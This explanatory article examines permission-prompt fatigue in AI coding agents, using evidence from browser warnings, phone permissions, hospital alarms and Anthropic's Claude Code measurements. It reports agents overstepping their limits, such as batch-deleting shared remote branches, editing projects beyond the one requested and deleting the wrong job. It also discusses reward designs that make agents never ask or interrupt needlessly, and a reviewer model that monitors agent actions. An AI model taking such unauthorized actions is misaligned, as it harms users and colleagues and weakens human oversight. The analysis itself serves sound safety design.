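# Permission-prompt fatigue and how often AI agents should interrupt users

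## What a permission request is for and why people stop reading it

A permission request, or permission prompt, is a message in which an AI agent asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. AI agents are language models that use software to run commands, edit files, send messages and make purchases. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers commonly build agents to ask first. This safeguard depends on the person reading the request, but people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them.

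A programmer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test and then "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the project's code). She means the stale branches on her own laptop. The agent asks permission before everything it does. It asks to read a configuration file, run the test suite, install a package (a bundle of other people's code from the internet), and finally delete eleven branches on the shared server, where her colleagues also keep their work. She approves all four requests, including the deletion she didn't intend.

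The four requests look much alike, but their stakes are very different. Reading a file changes nothing, and unless the file holds a password or something as private, she has little to decide. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skips that request. Anthropic's documentation lists file reads as needing no approval, and shell commands and file edits as needing it. For the test, she would see something like Anthropic's sample prompt, which has the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and four possible answers. She can say yes, say yes and stop further requests about that command, say yes and let a model review actions from then on, or say no.

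The package is harder to judge, because installing it can run code she has never seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files, gives the similar example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks like a routine setup command, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The deletion could do the most harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked for the same clean-up. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

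Every request also takes time to read, breaks the user's concentration, and delays the agent until someone answers. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recalls being in the middle of a software release when Claude Code asked, for the fourteenth time, to run a command that reads logs. Each time, the developer had to read the command, judge it, approve it, and work out where they were in the release. According to Anthropic, an agent in an application built with its agent toolkit stays paused until somebody answers, however long that takes. A programmer who goes to lunch can therefore return to find that the agent stopped at its second step.

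### What an approval can supply

Approving a permission request can serve to check for a mistake, grant authority, or record who took responsibility. One click usually serves all three purposes, so it is easy to miss that they are separate.

A permission request can catch an agent's mistake when the person knows something the agent does not. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for their own. A person who knows better can stop them, but has to read the request and find enough information in it to judge the action, and often there is not enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a person needs may lie outside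 the action itself. For example, an email with an attachment looks harmless to anyone who did not see which file the agent opened five steps earlier.

An agent can carry out an action correctly and still lack the authority to take it. Anthropic instructs the model that reviews Claude Code's actions to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion. An agent may also have access to more than the user wants it to change. One of the 18 software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects in the workspace.

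The record matters later, when someone wants to know who approved deleting the branches. Lecture slides from UT Austin set out a sequence of intent, approval, recheck and receipt. The receipt records the effect after it has been checked against the outside world, so the agent's own account is not the only evidence. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of those who answered the permission questions asked for lasting information or audit logs.

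If the programmer approves a request without reading it, she hasn't checked the action, but she has still authorized it and left a record under her name. She is now answerable for a deletion she never considered. There are also less disruptive ways to authorize and record actions. A standing rule, meaning a decision in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions, can authorize every future run of the test suite at once. A log can record actions that nobody had to approve. Catching a mistake that no rule covers most needs a person's attention at that moment, and it is the purpose that fails when she doesn't read the request.

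A clarifying question is a request for missing information, such as a preference, while a permission request is for authority to act. In Anthropic's documentation, an agent may need permission before it deletes files, or may need to ask which database to use for a new project. Both pause the agent, but they fail in different ways. In another of Anthropic's incident examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the agent had requested permission and shown an unfamiliar job number, the user could easily have approved it without thinking. Asking "which job?" would have required the user to identify the right one. Escalation is the broader term for handing a decision to a person instead of acting alone, and it includes both kinds of message.

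### How people learn to approve without reading

Suppose that the programmer's agent sends her 200 permission requests in a week, and that she ought to refuse two of them. The base rate, written *p*, is the share of proposed actions that the person ought to refuse, here 1%. The other 198 requests are false alarms, interruptions about actions that were fine. The catch rate, written *d*, is the probability that a person who gets a request about an action they ought to refuse does refuse it. If she stops one of the two, her catch rate is 50%. The click-through rate is the share of requests that people accept or dismiss in order to proceed. If she never refuses a harmless action, the week can go like this:

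| How she reads | Harmful actions she refuses | Catch rate | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request | 2 of 2 | 100% | 99% |
| Misses one | 1 of 2 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Never reads | 0 of 2 | 0% | 100% |

A user who reads every request carefully has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a user who reads none. A high approval rate, such as the 93% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, is therefore weak evidence by itself about whether anyone is reading. Requests that should be refused are also so rare that a user can go for days without seeing one, and she learns from experience that reading first would have changed nothing.

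Habituation means paying less attention to a message after seeing it many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) uses the classic definition, "decreased response to repeated stimulation". People stop noticing the hum of a refrigerator in the same way. Approval fatigue is the state in which a person approves requests by habit, without judging them, as the programmer might by the tenth `npm test`. Even a well-rested person can be in this state, despite the word "fatigue".

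A 2019 experiment separates the two and also shows the habit spreading. For *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notice styled after Firefox's request for a user's location reported their score, and they had to click "continue". A single security warning replaced one of these notices, after the first picture for some participants and after the fifteenth for others, who had by then clicked away 14 harmless notices.

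The warning that most resembled the notices was a request to use the participant's location. After 14 notices, the odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high as at the start, a rise in the fitted model from about one person in four to just under one in two. The odds nearly doubled for a similar-looking warning about installing a browser extension, though the evidence was weaker. Two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros, showed no significant change. To test for tiredness, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and those participants responded about as fast after 14 notices as after none. The task took around five minutes, with notices arriving far faster than in ordinary computer use, and the researchers acknowledge that people may also have become absorbed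 in the sorting or learned where to click. Even so, reaction times to the notices levelled off after about four, so the habit formed quickly.

People who use coding agents get used to approving harmless requests, and the habit carries over to harmful ones, which appear in the same box with the same keys to press. One developer, describing requests that all seemed alike, told Salerno and colleagues, "After that, I stopped caring." In their survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. People probably overstate how careful they are in self-reports like these.

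However, in the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This helps, but only if the person first notices that a request is for a deletion when the previous thirty were not.

An agent that constantly asks for permission can end up with no human check, because some people turn the requests off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents' reliance on the user makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission.

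### How training can teach an agent to ask too much or never

Developers can limit permission requests with rules around the agent, and they can also train the agent to be selective about when it asks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so training can only encourage behaviour that the reward measures.

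A reward that counts only finished tasks favours never asking for permission, because asking can hardly ever increase the reward. Approval leaves the agent where it would have been anyway, and refusal may prevent it from finishing the task. Such a reward is somewhat more favourable to clarifying questions, since an answer can help the agent finish, but guessing still carries no penalty. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests of coding agents give a lucky guess the same marks as a question that settled the matter. When they removed necessary information from tasks, some of the models they tested rarely asked for it, while others asked broad, poorly targeted questions.

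The opposite reward gives the agent credit for referring harmful actions to a person but doesn't penalize needless interruptions. An agent that asks about everything then gets the highest possible score, because it refers every harmful action. The reward doesn't account for the person having stopped reading after the fortieth request.

*Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) tested a version of this with a model that watches another agent work and can block actions that conflict with the user's known preferences. Before training, the model interrupted 494 times. After training in which a needless interruption scored zero, it interrupted 557 times, and the share of interruptions that resolved a real conflict fell to 68.4%. When training instead deducted a point for each needless interruption, the model interrupted 346 times, and the share was 81.2%. The model was interrupting a program, which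 does not get bored. Even without the deduction, the model still had a reason to stay silent, because a needless interruption forfeited the point that correct silence would have earned. This may be why interruptions rose by only 13%.

A penalty has a larger effect with simulated users in the loop. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents vague coding tasks and scored how often a session demanded little effort from the user. The score was 43.7 before training and barely changed, to 42.5, when training rewarded only task success. It rose to 75.6 when the reward also penalized demanding effort from the user and ignoring the user's preferences, but fell to 37.8 when the effort penalty was removed. Performance on the coding task was almost the same with the full reward (56.3) as with the task-only reward (56.8).

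These agents were asking for information. An agent deciding whether to ask for permission faces a harder tradeoff, because too high a penalty for asking could suppress the one request that mattered, about the eleven branches on the shared server, along with the thirty that didn't. The open questions are which actions deserve a person's attention and how to train an agent to recognize them.

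## What browser warnings, phone permissions and hospital alarms have shown

Web browsers, phones and hospital monitors were interrupting people with requests for decisions and alarms long before coding agents existed. Researchers have recorded how people respond, in some cases across millions of interruptions. People do stop paying attention, but how quickly and how completely depends on how often the warning is wrong, what it looks like, and how much trouble it is to obey.

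### How often people heed a browser warning

Many security researchers once assumed that people click through any warning that blocks what they want to do. Much of the evidence came from laboratory tests of SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm the identity of a website's server. In one set of tests, 55% to 100% of participants continued past the warning, depending on the browser and the task. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task.

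Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did on their own computers. Firefox and Chrome can report, for users who agree to share data, each time a warning appears and whether the user continues. Over about ten weeks in 2013 the two researchers collected 25,405,944 warnings. Some were SSL warnings. Others were malware warnings, about sites that spread harmful software, or phishing warnings, about sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Users clicked through these shares of them:

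| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning. SSL warnings are often wrong, because a badly configured server can trigger one even when no attacker is intercepting the connection. Earlier research had found such configuration mistakes on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites that use SSL. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings, by contrast, has so few errors that Akhawe and Felt treat them as negligible. People seem to respond to how often a warning turns out to matter, although the warnings also differed in wording and appearance.

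Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, which is harder to explain. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but the extra clicks probably deterred few people. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. People also clicked through Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to continue, then make however many clicks are required.

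Part of the gap arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome shows ten and records 90%. Similarly, if a programmer permanently allows a coding agent to run `npm test`, her approval rate on the remaining requests may fall even though she reads them no more carefully than before.

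Chrome also refused to let users past SSL warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could explain at most 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers. Design probably explains some of the rest. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using layout and colour to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

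The speed of users' decisions is another sign of fatigue. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Of those who turned back, 47% did so within 3.5 seconds. The most common type of SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Frequency may not explain the difference, since an expired certificate on a familiar site is also more surprising.

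Hardly anyone looked for more detail about SSL warnings. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of them, and no Firefox user in the sample of nearly 11,000 opened "Technical Details". Chrome stated the type of error in the warning's main text, and click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox left the type to a later dialog, where it made little difference to click-through.

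### How attention fades over days and weeks

Telemetry of this kind records whether people clicked, but not whether they looked. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Their main result, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, was a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. The response was more durable when the warning was polymorphic, meaning that its appearance changed between showings.

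Testing whether attention returns after a rest takes more than one session, so in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Participants rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied in appearance, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

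Brain activity in the visual areas fell with repetition during each session and only partly recovered overnight. By the fifth day, the recovery was no longer statistically significant. Participants' eyes rested on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the last. Attention to the changing warnings faded more slowly.

The same researchers then tested whether fading attention leads to worse decisions. They recruited students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks from an app store the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, including "Delete your photos" and "Charge purchases to your credit card". The instructions also warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

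The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average, and 37% of the lists contained a forbidden permission. These conditions are easier than supervising an agent that asks for permission dozens of times an hour, nearly always for something harmless. Yet the share of dangerous apps the students refused, which for agents is called the catch rate, fell from 87% to 55% in three weeks among those whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

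Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a dangerous app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that accepting these apps was harmless for both groups, while only one group saw changing warnings. The 21-point difference at the end is therefore good evidence that appearance matters. To keep the changing warnings novel, the store used 16 designs and moved each student to a new set of four every four days, but attention to these warnings was still declining when the experiment ended.

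### Making people look before they click

A designer can also prevent users from dismissing a dialog until they have dealt with the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs in *Your Attention Please* (2013) on people doing small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants believed they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in, and a dialog asked them to approve the installation. For some participants, the dialog named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

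With an ordinary dialog, 53 of 87 people (61%) installed the software from the fake publisher, almost the same as the 63% who installed it when the publisher was the real Microsoft. When participants had to retype the publisher's name first, 31 of 96 (32%) installed the fake. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick out the misspelled name, so they had evidently noticed it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that their antivirus software would protect them, which shows that making people read a fact does not ensure that they draw the right conclusion from it.

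Another experiment tested the designs on people who had already formed a habit. Participants had five minutes to answer as many identical dialogs as they could, and at first the only working answer was "yes". A line in the dialog showed how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, or after 22 dialogs in some groups, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

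Only 14% of people who saw the plain dialog noticed the instruction the first time, and 61% never acted on it. High-contrast yellow text on black had helped in the plug-in experiment, where people saw it once, but after repetition it did no better than the plain dialog. With the designs that required an action or imposed a delay, between 43% and 73% of people noticed the instruction the first time, and retyping the line worked best.

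These designs slow people down. One required people to sweep the mouse across the key line before "yes" would work. The median participant needed 37 seconds to do this the first time and under five seconds with practice. Even then, the step added three or four seconds to every dialog. Longer waits alone had little benefit. In a related experiment with permission requests, lengthening the delay from five seconds to ten reduced approvals of harmless requests as much as approvals of dangerous ones.

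The swipe design looked especially promising after a 2014 follow-up, in which it worked about as well after 20 dialogs as after one. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, used the original software to repeat part of that follow-up and got a less encouraging result. The table gives the share of people who noticed the changed instruction the first time, worked out from the counts in the replication:

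| Dialogs seen beforehand | Plain dialog, 2014 | Plain dialog, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

After 20 dialogs, swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed the instruction. Swiping had appeared to resist habituation, but people missed the instruction more often as they saw more dialogs.

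Participants in both experiments lost almost nothing by getting it wrong, a weakness that Busse and colleagues addressed in a further study with 1,236 people. Some of them earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened, but lost everything they had earned if they opened one signed "Unknown". The share of choices that broke the rules was 12 to 14 percentage points lower among people offered a bonus than among those without one. Seeing 20 harmless dialogs beforehand raised that share by 16 points, so having money at stake offset much of the habit without removing it. Swiping made a clear difference only for people who had seen the harmless dialogs first.

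### Phones and the move to asking at the time of use

Early versions of Android asked for permission once, when the user installed an app. The user saw a list of everything the app would be able to access and could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in 2011 and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know permissions existed.

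People could read the list without understanding it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Most respondents said they had cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe doing so in any detail. The two groups were different people, so the gap is only weak evidence that respondents exaggerated.

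The list also appeared too early, before the user had any idea how the app would use its access. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged every use of a protected resource, collecting 27 million data points. The phones also took occasional screenshots. At the end of the week, participants looked at some of these and said whether they had expected the access and whether they would have blocked it.

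At least 80% of participants would have blocked one or more permission requests, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of them. Their answers depended on whether they considered the data private and whether they understood why the app needed it. They were more likely to expect access by an app they could see on the screen. In one logged case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the phone's owner was playing Solitaire.

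Apps used protected resources more than 200 times an hour on average, so a phone that asked permission every time would interrupt its owner more than three times a minute. People in the study objected to a large share of these uses, but there were too many to ask about each one. Coding agents present the same problem when harmful actions are scattered among many harmless ones.

In 2015, Android adopted the iPhone's approach of asking for permission when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. Users can judge a request more easily at that moment because they can often see what prompted it. But their answer also covers later uses that may be quite different. Someone who lets a map app see her location while she is looking for a restaurant has not considered whether the app should see it overnight.

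Phone makers also limited how often an app could repeat a request. Since Android 11, released in 2020, if a user refuses an app the same permission twice, the system stops showing that request. Without such a limit, an app can repeat the request until the user gives in or taps the wrong button, and its developer has an incentive to design it that way.

Browsers met a similar problem with websites that ask to send notifications. *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (Bilogrevic et al., 2021) reported that notification requests made up 74% of all permission requests in Chrome. Users granted only 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android. Google responded by replacing the usual pop-up with a small icon or message for people who habitually refused notifications and on sites where most visitors refused them.

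Chrome tested a quieter way of handling permission requests, using past refusals to predict which ones were not worth an interruption. In a randomized test covering more than 40 million users and 100 million requests, the quieter version reduced unnecessary actions, such as closing an unwanted pop-up, by up to 30%, while the share of requests that users granted fell by less than 5%. This was fairly safe to try, because a website whose request goes unanswered sends no notifications, and the user can carry on reading.

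### What happens when hospital staff hear too many alarms

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about medical alarms. The commission's database held 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in a patient's death. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number is unknown. According to the alert, an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical response. Besides fatigue, the causes of the incidents included alarms with the wrong settings, alarms that staff could not hear, and alarms that staff had switched off, much as some users of coding agents turn off permission requests.

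In the 2014 study *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in one American hospital over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million. Most were silent, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues blamed unsuitable settings, the condition of particular patients and faults in the monitors' algorithms. The study did not measure how nurses responded, so it is evidence of the conditions that can cause alarm fatigue, not of its effects.

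Drug alerts are closer to an agent's permission requests. They appear when a doctor enters a prescription that the software flags as risky, and the doctor must change the order or override the alert to continue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably correct. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, or may already plan to monitor the side effect. A high override rate is therefore ambiguous, like a high approval rate for an agent's requests.

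In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied possible causes of alert fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders about recommended care fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with heavier workloads were not clearly less responsive. Responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline. The study is observational, but it suggests that uninformative repetition contributes more to alert fatigue than workload does.

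*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes an attempt to reduce alarms on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center. Staff silenced a class of minor warnings that stopped by themselves, and raised the more important ones to a level that required somebody to respond. Audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the unit recorded no harm from a missed alarm.

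This pilot covered one unit and had no comparison group. It lasted only a few weeks, so it would probably not have detected an increase of one missed emergency a year. The result is still useful to agent designers because the staff, besides removing alarms, decided which conditions needed a person and made those alarms harder to ignore.

### Why people miss things that are rare

People learn from false alarms that they can ignore a warning. A separate problem is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are actively searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects in a cluttered display, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did,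 and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The displays were no harder to read in the last case. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there. For permission requests, this would mean that the catch rate, *d*, depends on the base rate, *p*. A person who refuses 93% of harmful actions in a test where half are harmful may do much worse at work, where one in a hundred is harmful. Removing harmless requests saves time, and it also makes the harmful ones a larger share of those that remain, which may make them easier to catch.

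Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let participants correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. People had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and often realized their mistake a moment too late. Wolfe's group later found that with harder displays, more like real luggage, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

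The two explanations suggest different remedies. A short delay in which users can take back an approval would help those who notice the word "delete" just after pressing the key, but not those who never notice it. The percentages should not be applied directly to agents, because nobody in these experiments was reading shell commands, and deciding whether a command is safe involves more than spotting an object.

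### What carries over to agents

The app-store experiment gives some reason to think that users will habituate to agents' requests, even though an agent proposes different commands while a browser repeats the same SSL warning. The permissions listed in the experiment also differed from app to app, but students who always saw them in the same frame became much worse at refusing dangerous apps. Agents' requests usually share a frame too. An unfamiliar command may demand more thought than a familiar list of permissions, though, which could slow the decline.

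Agents also ask far more often. Students in that experiment saw about five requests a day and had nights and weekends to recover, while a programmer using an agent can receive five in a few minutes. The evidence on recovery suggests that the programmer would habituate faster, but none of these studies followed anyone through months of requests at that rate. Measurements from coding agents are a better guide to how well their approval prompts work.

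The consequences of refusing also differ. People lose nothing by refusing a website's notifications, and those who turn back from a phishing site lose only a page that was probably worthless. But a programmer who refuses an agent's request may stop work that she asked for and wants finished. Doctors are in a similar position when an alert interrupts a prescription, so their override rates are probably a closer comparison than the 7% rate at which Firefox users clicked past malware warnings. The Firefox rate is also less comparable because those warnings were almost always right.

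Technical skill may not make people much more likely to heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's most experimental version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. Some of them may have been investigating the sites on purpose, and the pattern did not hold for every warning. But the people most likely to use coding agents resemble these technical users, who often clicked through warnings at higher rates.

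Designs that force attention are best suited to agent requests that are rare and serious. Four extra seconds is reasonable before an agent deletes branches on a shared server. At 200 requests a day, it would add up to more than 13 minutes, and the replication suggests that the design would become less effective with use. Even when it works, it only makes the programmer look at the command, and she still has to know whose branches they are. Looking did not stop the 23 people who noticed "Miicr0s0ft" from installing the software.

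## Measuring how much protection users' approvals give

An agent's developer can easily count how often users approve its requests. In the earlier example of 200 requests a week, the programmer never refused a harmless one, so reading carefully still lowered her approval rate slightly. Real users also refuse some harmless requests, which can completely hide the effect of careful reading on the approval rate.

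Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are for harmful actions. A careful user refuses all of them, along with 2% of the harmless requests. A careless user refuses 13.6% of the harmful requests and about 2.9% of the harmless ones.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 9,900 | 198 | 287 |
| All refusals | 298 | 301 |
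| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful actions that run | 0 | 86 |

If *p* is the base rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that a person refuses, then:

approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p* is 1%, raising *f* from 2% to 3% lowers the approval rate by almost as much as raising *d* from zero to 100%. People refuse harmless requests because they have changed their minds or prefer another command, so *f* could easily vary that much between users. An approval rate of 97% is therefore compatible with any catch rate.

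When harmful requests outnumber refusals, the approval rate limits the share of harmful requests a user can stop. If 6% of requests are harmful and a user refuses 3% of all requests, she has stopped at most half of the harmful ones. Calculating this limit requires knowing what share of requests are harmful, which can't be determined from a count of approvals.

The published figures for Claude Code have the same weakness. Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of permission requests. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%, so the share of refusals fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may propose fewer actions that anyone would want to refuse, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Neither post gives the period or the number of requests behind its figure.

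The 97% figure also excludes commands that users have permanently allowed and people who have turned permission requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do not approve everything. The gap could arise because people read plans and ignore permission requests, or because they read both and find more to object to in plans. A plan covers many decisions at once, so it is more likely to contain something the user wants to change, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for a better one.

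### Planting a test request

An evaluator can measure the catch rate directly by planting requests that a user ought to refuse. The evaluator replaces the text of an ordinary request with a dangerous command, records the user's answer, and makes sure that the command doesn't run even if the user approves it.

Many airports already test their baggage screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. Airports can also use the screeners' responses to measure their performance.

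Anthropic used this method in a study it published with its August 2026 announcement. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

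Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for similar testers in the same conditions is probably between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic also gave the commands to Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a model that checks proposed actions in place of the user. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The post gives the number of commands on which the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

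| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer model allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been spread evenly across all the commands, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed were probably harder for people as well. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% for the reviewer alone to 89.6%.

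The testers' catch rate also fell as they saw more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, though, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their own work, failed to recognize the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

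### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code. The code wasn't theirs, they had a paid task to finish, and no real project was at risk. Some may have assumed they couldn't destroy anything important in a study. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem, and participants in Busse and colleagues' experiments were more careful when they had money at stake.

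A programmer also knows things about her own project that a hired tester does not, such as which branches her colleagues are using. For both reasons, the catch rate in ordinary work may be higher than 13.6%. It could also be lower, because the testers knew somebody was evaluating them. A programmer who has used an agent for months may also have a stronger habit of approving, which would lower the rate too.

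The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Each tester received only one dangerous request, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had answered 50 requests before it arrived may have been working faster or been less careful from the start. The post does not report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. However, the decline is consistent with the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, which followed the same students throughout.

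The study tested each person only once, so it also cannot show how the catch rate varies between people. Perhaps 14% of the testers read every request and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone reads about one request in seven. In the first case, a company could make the careful readers responsible for risky approvals, but in the second there would be no such group.

The post does not report how many harmless requests the testers or the automatic reviewer refused in the experiment. This limits the comparison between them, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands but be useless. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the reviewer on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That suggests the reviewer did not reach 89% by blocking almost everything, though the 0.4% figure comes from an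 earlier version and different actions.

The earlier post also reported a test of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully checks every action would arguably be worse off relying on the reviewer. The 2026 experiment does not contradict this, because it measured what testers did rather than what a careful person could do.

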